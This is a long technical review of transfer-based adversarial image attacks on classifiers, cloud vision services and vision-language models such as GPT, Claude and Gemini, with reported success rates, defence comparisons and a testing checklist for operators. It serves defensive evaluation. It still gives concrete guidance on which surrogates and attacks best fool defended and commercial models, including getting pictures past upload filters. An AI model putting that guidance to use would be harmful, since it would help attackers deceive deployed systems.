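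A fair comparison for the five-rate version of input dropout would be DI-TI-MI with five randomly resized copies in each of 50 steps. Both attacks would then compute 250 gradients per image, so any difference in their results would come from how they change the copies.

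## What transfer means for systems the attacker cannot inspect

In nearly all of these rankings, the target is a public model that was trained on the same photographs as the surrogate and chooses among the same 1,000 labels. The operator of a commercial service rarely publishes its architecture, weights or training data, and the service may resize or compress an upload before any network processes it. The service may also return several labels, each with its own confidence score. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) show in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* that Rekognition, Amazon's image service, labelled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. A test that checks only the top label would count this as an error, even though the photograph was not altered.

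### What the attacker may know

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image, how much information each query returns, how closely the attacker's own data match the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. Public pretrained models make the last two harder to apply, because an attacker who downloads one benefits from its training data without having that data.

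Most of the transfer attacks that Suya and colleagues survey assume that the attacker's data completely matches the target model's training data. With a commercial service, the situation is closer to no match, which researchers began studying only recently. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attack success can fall sharply without this match, so transfer rates between two ImageNet models are probably optimistic for an attacker who faces an unknown service.

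Being able to query a system helps the attacker, and how much it helps depends on what the system returns. With 10,000 queries, the best attack that saw only the predicted label succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw the confidence for every class almost always succeeded. Many real services return scores for only the few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for this case. They built a stronger one, but over most of the query range it still did worse than an attack that ignored the scores, so the scores clearly contain extra information that current methods fail to use well.

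Surrogates can reduce the number of queries an attack needs even when they don't change its success rate. Square Attack, a random search, needed an average of 2,317 queries per image when given full confidence scores. Suya and colleagues first submitted examples made on four surrogates, then ran the search only on the images that failed to transfer. The average fell to 117 queries, and both versions succeeded every time. A limit of a few hundred queries would therefore hinder the attack without surrogates far more than the attack with them.

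An attacker who cannot query the target also cannot tell when to stop iterating. In the same tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, long before success on the target levelled off. The surrogate's loss was no better a guide, since it kept rising to the end of the run even though success against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 peaked at around ten steps.

### Four cloud services in 2022

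Mao and colleagues ran the first large test of transfer on commercial image services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. For object classification, they chose 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and made adversarial versions of each with 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, for 36,000 images in total. Most surrogates were ResNets of three depths, some pretrained on all of ImageNet and some trained only on about 5,000 pictures. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and the researchers concede that some of the noise was visible.

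To score the answers, they listed by hand the labels that each service could reasonably give for each class. An attack succeeded if none of these labels appeared above a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two. They also recorded a matching rate, the share of images for which the service returned the same wrong class as the surrogate. These are the averages over the ResNet surrogates:

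| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Both outcomes can occur for one image because a service returns several labels. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, which depend on the ten classes, the label lists and the thresholds.

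Some of the 23.2% success rate on Google may not be due to the attacks. Three of the nine attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and across all the services they scored about five points below the average. If the same difference holds on Google alone, they succeeded about 18% of the time there. Most of those successes are more likely to come from errors Google would make on the unaltered images, or from correct labels that fell just short of the threshold, than from transfer.

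The group also tested random noise that moved every value up or down by the full budget, redrawing it up to 1,000 times until the surrogate gave a wrong answer. This method used no gradients, yet its misclassification rates were 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on Amazon. The study's regression puts FGSM, one of its two best attacks, at only about 30% on Google and 14% on Aliyun. At a budget this large, a service may fail simply because the picture is noisy, so a transfer test needs a noise baseline to separate those failures from ones caused by the attack.

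Several laboratory findings did not carry over:

- Demontis and colleagues had recommended simple surrogates. On the cloud services, VGG-16 beat both the shallower and the deeper VGG networks by about 8 points, and the depth of a ResNet made no clear difference for object classification. The two studies define simplicity differently, however: one by regularisation and the variability of the loss, the other by the number of layers.
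- Pretraining made the surrogates more accurate, but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. A surrogate that is better at the task is therefore not simply "more similar" to the target.
- Adversarial training of the surrogate had little effect on object classification and reduced success slightly in a second task, telling men from women in photographs. Mao and colleagues did not vary its strength, so this does not rule out a benefit from very slight robustness.
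- An earlier study had found that VGG networks were by far the best surrogates. No family of architectures dominated here.

One finding that did hold up was that FGSM transferred better than its ten-step version, as it had between some laboratory models. This is probably because FGSM changes the image more at the same budget. Success correlated above 0.8 with the overall length of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any value.

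The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its attacks predate momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, and the companies have had years to replace the models.

### Google Cloud Vision with newer attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested the Google service again in their 2025 evaluation, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and 100 images per attack. PGD succeeded 55% of the time, MI 61%, TI 62% and DI 65%. The trained generators did best, with 86% for CDA and 94% for the strongest.

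These rates are far higher than Google's 23.2% in 2022, despite the smaller budget. The attacks were stronger, but the scoring was also much looser, since any change in the top label counted as a success. A service with tens of thousands of labels might switch from "dog" to "Labrador", which would count even though both labels are correct. An unknown commercial model seems unlikely to be more than twice as easy to fool as the undefended ViT, where PGD reached only 21.2%. Measuring how often light random noise changes the top label would show how much of the 55% is due to the attack.

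The ranking is also uncertain. With 100 images, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish DI's 65% from the 61% to 67% of the other input transformations. Admix has the highest of these rates, although it came last among these transformations in the laboratory comparison. Only the best generators have a lead large enough to trust.

### Models that describe pictures

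A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in words, not from a fixed list of labels. Researchers therefore test an attack by asking the model to describe the image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the description no longer fits the image, and a targeted attack succeeds if the description fits something the attacker chose.

The success rate can differ several-fold depending on which of these aims is measured. *SGHA-Attack* (February 2026) reports that its images fooled Claude 3.5 in 67% of cases but produced the chosen description in only 26%. For M-Attack, an earlier method, the two rates were 52% and 7%, so a paper could report either figure for the same images on the same model.

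Success rates also depend on the threshold for counting a success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (June 2026) reports untargeted success of 67.71% on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o. It counts a success when an automatic score for the match between image and text falls below a threshold. A lower threshold would give a lower rate, so the paper also averages over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40. Averaging makes the comparison between attacks more reliable, but it does not measure how many of the descriptions a person would call wrong.

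*DarkLLM* (2026), from May, includes targeted results for two existing attacks on several commercial models:

| Target model | M-Attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 23% |

The newer models resisted both attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (July 2026) similarly found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models, although its attacks altered the text as well as the image.

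It is less clear whether commercial models are harder to attack than public ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (February 2026) states that ordinary transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the surrogate. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, it reports results only for a stronger setting with several surrogates and random resizing. But in the May results, M-Attack succeeded less often on the public model Qwen3-VL-8B (52%) than on GPT-4o.

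Newer models look less safe in the most recent results. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) tested targeted attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 image pairs per model. Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best earlier attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna, success rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. The gains were much smaller on Claude Opus 5 (7.3 points) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.9 points).

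The inventors reported these figures for their own method, and the studies used different images and scoring, so 66.7% in October cannot be compared with 34% in May. Comparing the attacks within the October test is more informative. Someone who had checked GPT-5.6 Luna with the better of the two earlier attacks would have reported less than half the rate that the new attack reached.

### How to read a low rate

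A rate of 20% sounds reassuring, but an attacker may be able to try more than once. If each image works with probability 0.2, independently of the others, all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. At least one works with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893, or about 89%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Ten images made on one surrogate by one attack tend to share their weaknesses, so a system that resists the first will probably resist the others. Suppose that the rate of 20% is an average over many systems and the attacker does not know which kind a given system is:

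| What lies behind the 20% | At least one of ten works |
|---|---|
| Every system is fooled 20% of the time | 89% |
| Half are fooled 30% of the time, half 10% | 81% |
| Half are fooled 40% of the time, half never | 50% |
| A fifth are always fooled, the rest never | 20% |

The same average can therefore mean anything from a 20% to an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts works. Success varies by picture as well as by system. Mao and colleagues found that photographs the surrogate misread before the attack produced more transferable examples, so ten versions of one easy photograph are less useful to an attacker than ten different photographs. A study could report the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts worked, which needs no assumption about independence.

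Clean error has to be removed before this calculation. If a system misreads 15% of unaltered images and 20% of attacked ones, the attack causes errors on about 5.9% of the images the system would otherwise have read correctly. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts on such images succeeds is then 45%, not the 89% obtained from the 20% error rate.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker trying to get one forbidden picture past an upload filter can tolerate nine rejections, unless the operator notices them. With only one attempt, the attacker has just a 20% chance of success.

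### What an operator can conclude

Suppose a system's operator takes pictures that the system classifies correctly, uses public models to turn them into adversarial examples, and submits them through the normal upload path. If 30% of them cause real errors, well above the rate for random noise of the same size, an outsider with no inside access could probably do about as well. A better-equipped attacker could do better, so 30% is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the risk.

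A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If none of 100 examples works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time. The result also applies only to the attacks and system version tested. A stronger attack can double the success rate without any change to the model, as in the case of GPT-5.6 Luna.

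The choice of surrogate deserves the most care. Many operators fine-tune a public model on their own data. An attacker who guesses which public model they used has a far better surrogate than any in a standard benchmark, so the operator should include that model's original weights in the test. Without them, the test measures only how well the system resists attackers who haven't identified the model.

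Tests with public surrogates, however many are used, cannot measure what an attacker could do with queries or with a private model trained on similar data. The operator can partly fill this gap by running a white-box attack, since it has access to the system's own gradients. If that attack succeeds 95% of the time and transferred examples succeed 5% of the time, the system is easy to fool, and its security depends on attackers not finding a better surrogate. If the white-box attack also fails, and the operator has checked that the defence isn't just hiding useful gradients, the low transfer rate is much stronger evidence that the system is robust.

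## Which defences hold against transferred examples

An operator whose system fails a transfer test can choose among several kinds of defence. Each works only if a certain assumption about the attack holds, and the techniques that improve transfer make most of these assumptions false.

| Defence | Works as long as | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | the perturbation resembles those that simple attacks make on ordinary networks | gradient smoothing, long runs and several surrogates |
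| Multi-step adversarial training | the perturbation stays within the training budget | a larger budget, or a surrogate with similar training |
| Denoising and purification | the perturbation looks like noise and not like part of the picture | coarse perturbations, and gradients averaged over many altered copies |
| Randomised smoothing | the perturbation is short compared with the added noise | perturbations that use the full budget and survive the noise |
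| Random resizing or dropout at test time | the perturbation depends on exact pixel positions or values | attacks that apply similar random changes while they run |

### Two kinds of adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training adds examples made on other networks to the training data. Those networks stay fixed, so their examples do not adapt as the defended model learns. The original recipe also makes them with one-step attacks. If δₛ is the perturbation made on a fixed network s, training minimises the average of

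J(x, y) + J(x + δₛ, y).

Multi-step adversarial training attacks the model itself throughout its training. It looks for weights that minimise the average of

max J(x + δ, y), where the maximum covers every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

PGD approximates this maximum in small steps. Any transferred perturbation within the budget is a candidate for δ, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. If the maximum is small, the model resists the perturbation no matter which surrogate or attack produced it. The protection is only partial in practice, because PGD may miss the true maximum, and that maximum stays large for many images even after training. Ensemble adversarial training gives no similar reason to expect resistance to perturbations unlike δₛ.

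This difference most likely explains why the best attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded 96.2% of the time on one group of defended models and about 10% on another. The first group consists of the three Inception-type networks, all trained with ensemble adversarial training. One of them, an Inception-v3, resisted simple attacks well. Examples made on an ordinary Inception-v3 fooled it 11.2% of the time with I-FGSM and 15.0% with DI. Adding momentum and gradient smoothing to DI raised the rate to 50.5%. Smoothing probably accounts for most of the increase, since Dong, Liao and colleagues reached only 15.1% on a similar model with momentum alone. Ensemble adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the fine-grained patterns of one-step attacks, but it doesn't include the coarse patches that smoothing produces.

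The second group had multi-step adversarial training. Two of its three models also contain layers that remove noise from the network's internal features, while the one labelled "Baseline" had the same kind of training without those layers. All the examples below come from four ordinary surrogates:

| Target | DI-TI-MI | With dropout | With five dropout rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising layers | 6.3% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
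| ResNet-152 with denoising layers | 4.3% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-152 baseline, no denoising layers | 5.7% | 10.5% | 9.7% |

The baseline did as well as the others, so the training explains the low rates better than the denoising does. The rates are still surprisingly low for such models. Zhao and colleagues found that a model of the same type misclassified 18.6% of clean images, so Xie and colleagues may have left out images that these targets already misclassified.

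### Robust models against ordinary surrogates

A larger test also found that multi-step adversarial training blocks nearly all examples made on ordinary networks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the model's prediction, so errors on unaltered images did not raise the success rates.

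On an undefended ResNet-50, LGV succeeded 90.1% of the time. These are some of the rates on two defended models:

| Attack | ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | Swin-L, near the top of the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| DI | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| TI | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| LGV | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Square, which queries the target | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack, with white-box access | 43.8% | 26.0% |

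Of the training recipes tested, the Swin-L model's gave the best protection. It combined adversarial training with extra pretraining, heavy data augmentation and averaged weights. Making a model larger without changing the recipe did little to protect it against transferred examples, even where it helped against AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks.

Running the attacks for five times as many steps did not help much either. In a separate test, apparently at a perturbation budget of 16, this raised MI's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 from 10.5% to 12.7%, and TI's from 15.6% to 18.7%. Extra steps on an ordinary surrogate therefore seem not to be enough to overcome this defence, although they contributed to the gains on the ensemble-trained Inception networks.

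The model ranked second on the leaderboard for robustness to AutoAttack did much worse against transferred examples than its rank suggested. It combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary network to recover some clean accuracy. MI, DI and several other transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, because the attacks were generated on ordinary surrogates. A good white-box score is useful evidence of resistance to transfer, but it does not replace a transfer test.

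### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can also download a robust model and use it as the surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied this in *Defense That Attacks* by adversarially training 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. They used a form of multi-step adversarial training that needs less compute because it reuses each backward pass to update both the model's weights and the perturbation.

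The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-v2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets. Each architecture had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, making eight surrogate models and sixteen target models. The test set was 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each class. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels, and it had a budget of 16.

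The last column below is the fall in accuracy as a share of the clean accuracy, calculated from the results for individual models:

| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
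| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The adversarially trained surrogates were stronger in all 32 pairs with an adversarially trained target and in 27 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target. In three of the five exceptions, the ordinary surrogate and the target came from the same family, as with DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate from that family.

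Awad and colleagues attribute the result to differences in which parts of an image each model uses. In an image of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. Perturbing a body part should affect many models, because they all need it to recognise the bird. This explanation is plausible, but a few example images are weak evidence for it.

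Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates lowered attack success on an undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35.2 points compared with ordinary surrogates, but raised it on robust targets by an average of 6.4 points. For example, the success rate of Ghost Networks rose from 0.5% to 8.2% on the Swin-L model, and that of BASES, which also queries the target, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

Differences in the strength of adversarial training probably explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models with a budget of only 2 and attacked with a budget of 16. Djilani and colleagues used strongly robust surrogates from a leaderboard with a budget of 4, and attacked with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues found that transfer to ordinary targets first rises and then falls as adversarial training gets stronger, which fits both results. A strongly robust surrogate may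 also resist the examples crafted on it at a budget of 4, in which case they fool neither the surrogate nor the target.

The weak training also makes the 13.2% less alarming than it looks. The robust DenseNet-201 in this collection kept only 15.4% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly with a budget of 4, so it could hardly withstand a good transfer attack with a budget of 16. Both studies still find that a robust model is much easier to fool with examples made on another robust model than with examples made on an ordinary one, which is the result that matters most for a defender. The 10% that Xie and colleagues report and the 1% to 3% on RobustBench models come from attacks that did not use a robust source model.

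### Cleaning the image

Denoisers and purifiers try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, which they leave unchanged. HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 contest, was trained on adversarial examples, so it can fail on perturbations unlike those in its training data, as ensemble adversarial training can. NRP is another trained purifier. DiffPure, the diffusion purification method from the earlier comparison, needs no adversarial examples in training, but it works only if the noise it adds hides the perturbation without hiding the picture.

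Wang and colleagues tested these three with randomised smoothing and an adversarially trained model. The table compares MI with the two strongest attacks on defended models. The last column gives the lowest rate any untargeted attack reached, a rough upper limit on clean error.

| Defence | MI | OPS | DRA | Lowest rate of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 17.9% | 98.1% | 93.2% | 1% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 8% |
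| NRP | 58.5% | 92.5% | 86.4% | 15% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 69.4% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 60.9% | 70.8% | 38% |

HGD and DiffPure look like the best defences when tested with MI, but HGD looks like the worst when tested with OPS. Testing only with MI would therefore have led someone to choose a defence that fails almost completely against stronger attacks. The adversarially trained model looks poor against MI because of its errors on clean images, but its error rate rises far less under the stronger attacks.

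Attacks weaker than OPS also defeat HGD. DI succeeded against it 42.0% of the time, BSR 84.7% and MEF 86.7%. The same attacks had lower success rates against ViT, an undefended transformer, at 27.5%, 54.3% and 68.4% respectively. Choosing an architecture unlike the attacker's ResNet-50 gave more protection than this denoiser, although that advantage would disappear if the attacker used a transformer as the surrogate.

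The purifiers have different weaknesses. When the attacker used four ordinary surrogates instead of one, success against NRP rose from 58.5% to 93.8%, but success against DiffPure rose only from 13.3% to 20.6%. Coarse perturbations, such as those from TI and PI, do more damage to DiffPure. MFI, which mixes fine detail from other images into the input while computing gradients, also reached 46.5% against DiffPure. OPS combines random perturbations with many transformations, so its examples have to work after many kinds of disturbance, which may be why they also survive purification.

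### Smoothing and random changes

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class wins with probability p, where p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the limit applies to the perturbation's overall length. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the protected length is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

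The benchmark's attacks far exceed the protected length. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 has a length of 24.3, about 21 times that limit. The guarantee therefore barely applies to the benchmark's results. Smoothing still withstood most attacks reasonably well. Apart from OPS and DRA, no untargeted attack had a success rate above 44.9%. This is an experimental result, so a better attack could overturn it.

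Random resizing and dropout at test time have no such guarantee. They disrupt perturbations that fit the image too exactly. If r is the random change, an attacker who knows roughly how the system draws it can maximise the average loss J(r(x′), y) over many draws. DI does this for resizing, and its largest gain in the contest tests was against a defence that itself resized images at random. Input dropout does the same for dropout at test time. An attacker who can resubmit an image to a random defence also gets a new chance each time.

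Random noise is more useful against query attacks, because it makes the model's answers a less reliable guide to the attacker's next attempt. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues measured this in *PubDef* (2023), using Square Attack with 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to an otherwise undefended model raised its accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.3% to 89.2%.

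### Fine-tuning the surrogate

DRA, the Distribution Relevant Attack, did better than OPS against both adversarial training and smoothing, although OPS had the higher average over all thirteen models. It changes the surrogate before the attack starts. Besides the usual classification loss, its fine-tuning penalises the distance between two gradients:

‖∇ₓ log p(y | x) − ∇ₓ log q(x | y)‖².

Here p(y | x) is the probability the surrogate gives the true class, and q(x | y) describes how likely an image is among real images of that class. The second gradient points towards more typical images of the class. Nobody can compute it exactly for photographs, so training has to estimate it.

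After fine-tuning, lowering the surrogate's confidence should also make the image less typical of its class. For a photograph of a dog, the attack should weaken the dog-like features instead of exploiting a quirk of one ResNet-50. A robust target relies on those same features, which would explain DRA's 70.8% success rate on the adversarially trained model. No untargeted attack other than DRA and OPS exceeded 50.5% there. If the model misclassifies 38% of the images without any attack, DRA fooled it on about 53% of the rest and OPS on about 37%.

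With DRA, an attacker may not need a published robust model to get through adversarial training. DRA also shows that attacks built on unmodified public models are a limited test of a defence. Its results on adversarial training come from a single target model, so we don't yet know how well it works against stronger ones, such as the Swin-L from RobustBench.

### Targeted attacks

An attacker who needs one particular wrong label has a much harder task against most of these defences. Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps and a budget of 16:

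| Targeted attack | VGG-16, undefended | HGD | DiffPure | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 80.5% | 86.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| M3D, a trained generator | 89.2% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 56.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| OPS | 19.7% | 70.0% | 39.1% | 36.3% | 45.2% |

No targeted attack had a success rate above 0.4% against smoothing or the adversarially trained model, except OPS, whose figures may include any wrong label as a success. HGD again gave little protection.

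The near-zero rates are reassuring for a system where only a specific error is dangerous, such as a face recogniser that might accept a stranger as one particular employee. They are less relevant to a content filter, where any harmless label lets the picture through. The surrogates had ordinary training, so a targeted attack made on a robust surrogate could succeed more often.

### Training against public models

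PubDef uses the same idea as ensemble adversarial training but chooses its examples better. Sitawarin and colleagues designed it for an attacker who can download any public model for the task but cannot train or fine-tune one or use repeated queries to build an attack. The defender therefore runs PGD on a few public models in advance and trains on the resulting examples together with clean images.

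The choice of those models matters more than their number. The group sorted public models by their training: ordinary, adversarial with a limit on each pixel's change, adversarial with a limit on the perturbation's overall length, and training for robustness to image corruption such as blur. They used one model of each type for CIFAR-10 but only three models for ImageNet, because public models trained with the length limit were hard to find. Leaving out the length-limited model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points in one test, and leaving out the corruption-robust model lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

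The evaluation attacked each defence with every combination of 24 public models and 11 attacks, and reported the worst of the 264 results. These are the figures for ImageNet:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef kept 70.6% accuracy on the attacks it had trained against, and its accuracy was 7.6 points lower on the worst unseen attack. On CIFAR-10, it kept 88.6% accuracy under the worst attack, compared with 59.6% for DVERGE and 66.7% for TRS, which both train several networks to have different weaknesses. An attack on four public models at once did no better than the best attack on one.

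The 36.2% for adversarial training is close to the 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack that Djilani and colleagues list for what appears to be the same ResNet-50. If the two tests used the same budget, one of the public models was almost as useful to the attacker as the target's own gradients. Attacks from ordinary surrogates, by contrast, succeeded less than 3% of the time.

PubDef also takes less time to train than adversarial training. If one epoch of adversarial training takes time T, 50 epochs take 50T. PubDef takes 16T to generate its examples and 0.2T per epoch, so 50 epochs take 26T. The examples can be reused for later models.

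PubDef's main weakness is that it protects only against the attacker it was designed for. PGD with access to the weights reduces its accuracy to 0%. An attacker with a private surrogate could probably get past it too, and DRA falls outside PubDef's assumptions because DRA fine-tunes the surrogate. The 264 attacks date from 2023 or earlier, so the 63.0% is not a safe estimate for OPS. On CIFAR-10, query attacks reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise raised that to 79.8%, with a clean accuracy of 88.9%.

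### Choosing and testing a defence

1. **Describe the attacker.** Decide whether the attacker could obtain the weights, send many queries, resubmit a failed image, train a surrogate or guess which public model the system started from. Decide also whether any wrong answer does harm or only a particular one.

2. **Work out what clean accuracy is worth.** Suppose a share a of all images is adversarial and every error costs the same. On the ImageNet figures above, adversarial training beats no defence when 36.2a > 17.4(1 − a), which means that more than 32% of images must be adversarial. For PubDef the threshold is 2.8%. If an error on an adversarial image costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the thresholds fall to about 0.5% and 0.03%.

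3. **Pick the main defence.** PubDef suits a system with secret weights, limited queries and little clean accuracy to spare. Multi-step adversarial training is the better choice if the weights could leak or attackers can train their own surrogates. A purifier such as DiffPure can be added to either, but the benchmark gives no reason to rely on one alone. HGD and ensemble adversarial training are poor choices against current attacks.

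4. **Build a varied set of surrogates.** Include an ordinary convolutional network, an ordinary transformer, a slightly robust model and a strongly robust one, as well as the public model from which the system was fine-tuned. Keep some of them out of the defence's training, or the test will only measure how well it remembers them.

5. **Attack the condition on which the defence depends.** Use smoothed gradients against ensemble adversarial training and purifiers, and the defence's own random changes against random resizing or dropout. Then run OPS and DRA against every candidate. MI is useful as a baseline, but a low rate under MI is no reason to deploy anything.

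6. **Attack the complete system with its own gradients.** For a random defence, average the gradients over many draws. A purifier may block or distort gradients, so a failed white-box attack on one needs a second attempt with an approximation of the purifier's backward pass.

7. **Report the clean accuracy next to the worst result.** Give both for the undefended system as well, at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, with targeted attacks listed separately. An average over attacks is misleading here, because an attacker needs only the one that works.

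8. **Keep the weights private and repeat the test.** Publishing a robust model gives attackers a good surrogate for other robust models, including the operator's next version. Save the clean test images and the surrogates, so that a new attack can be run on the same set as soon as its code appears.
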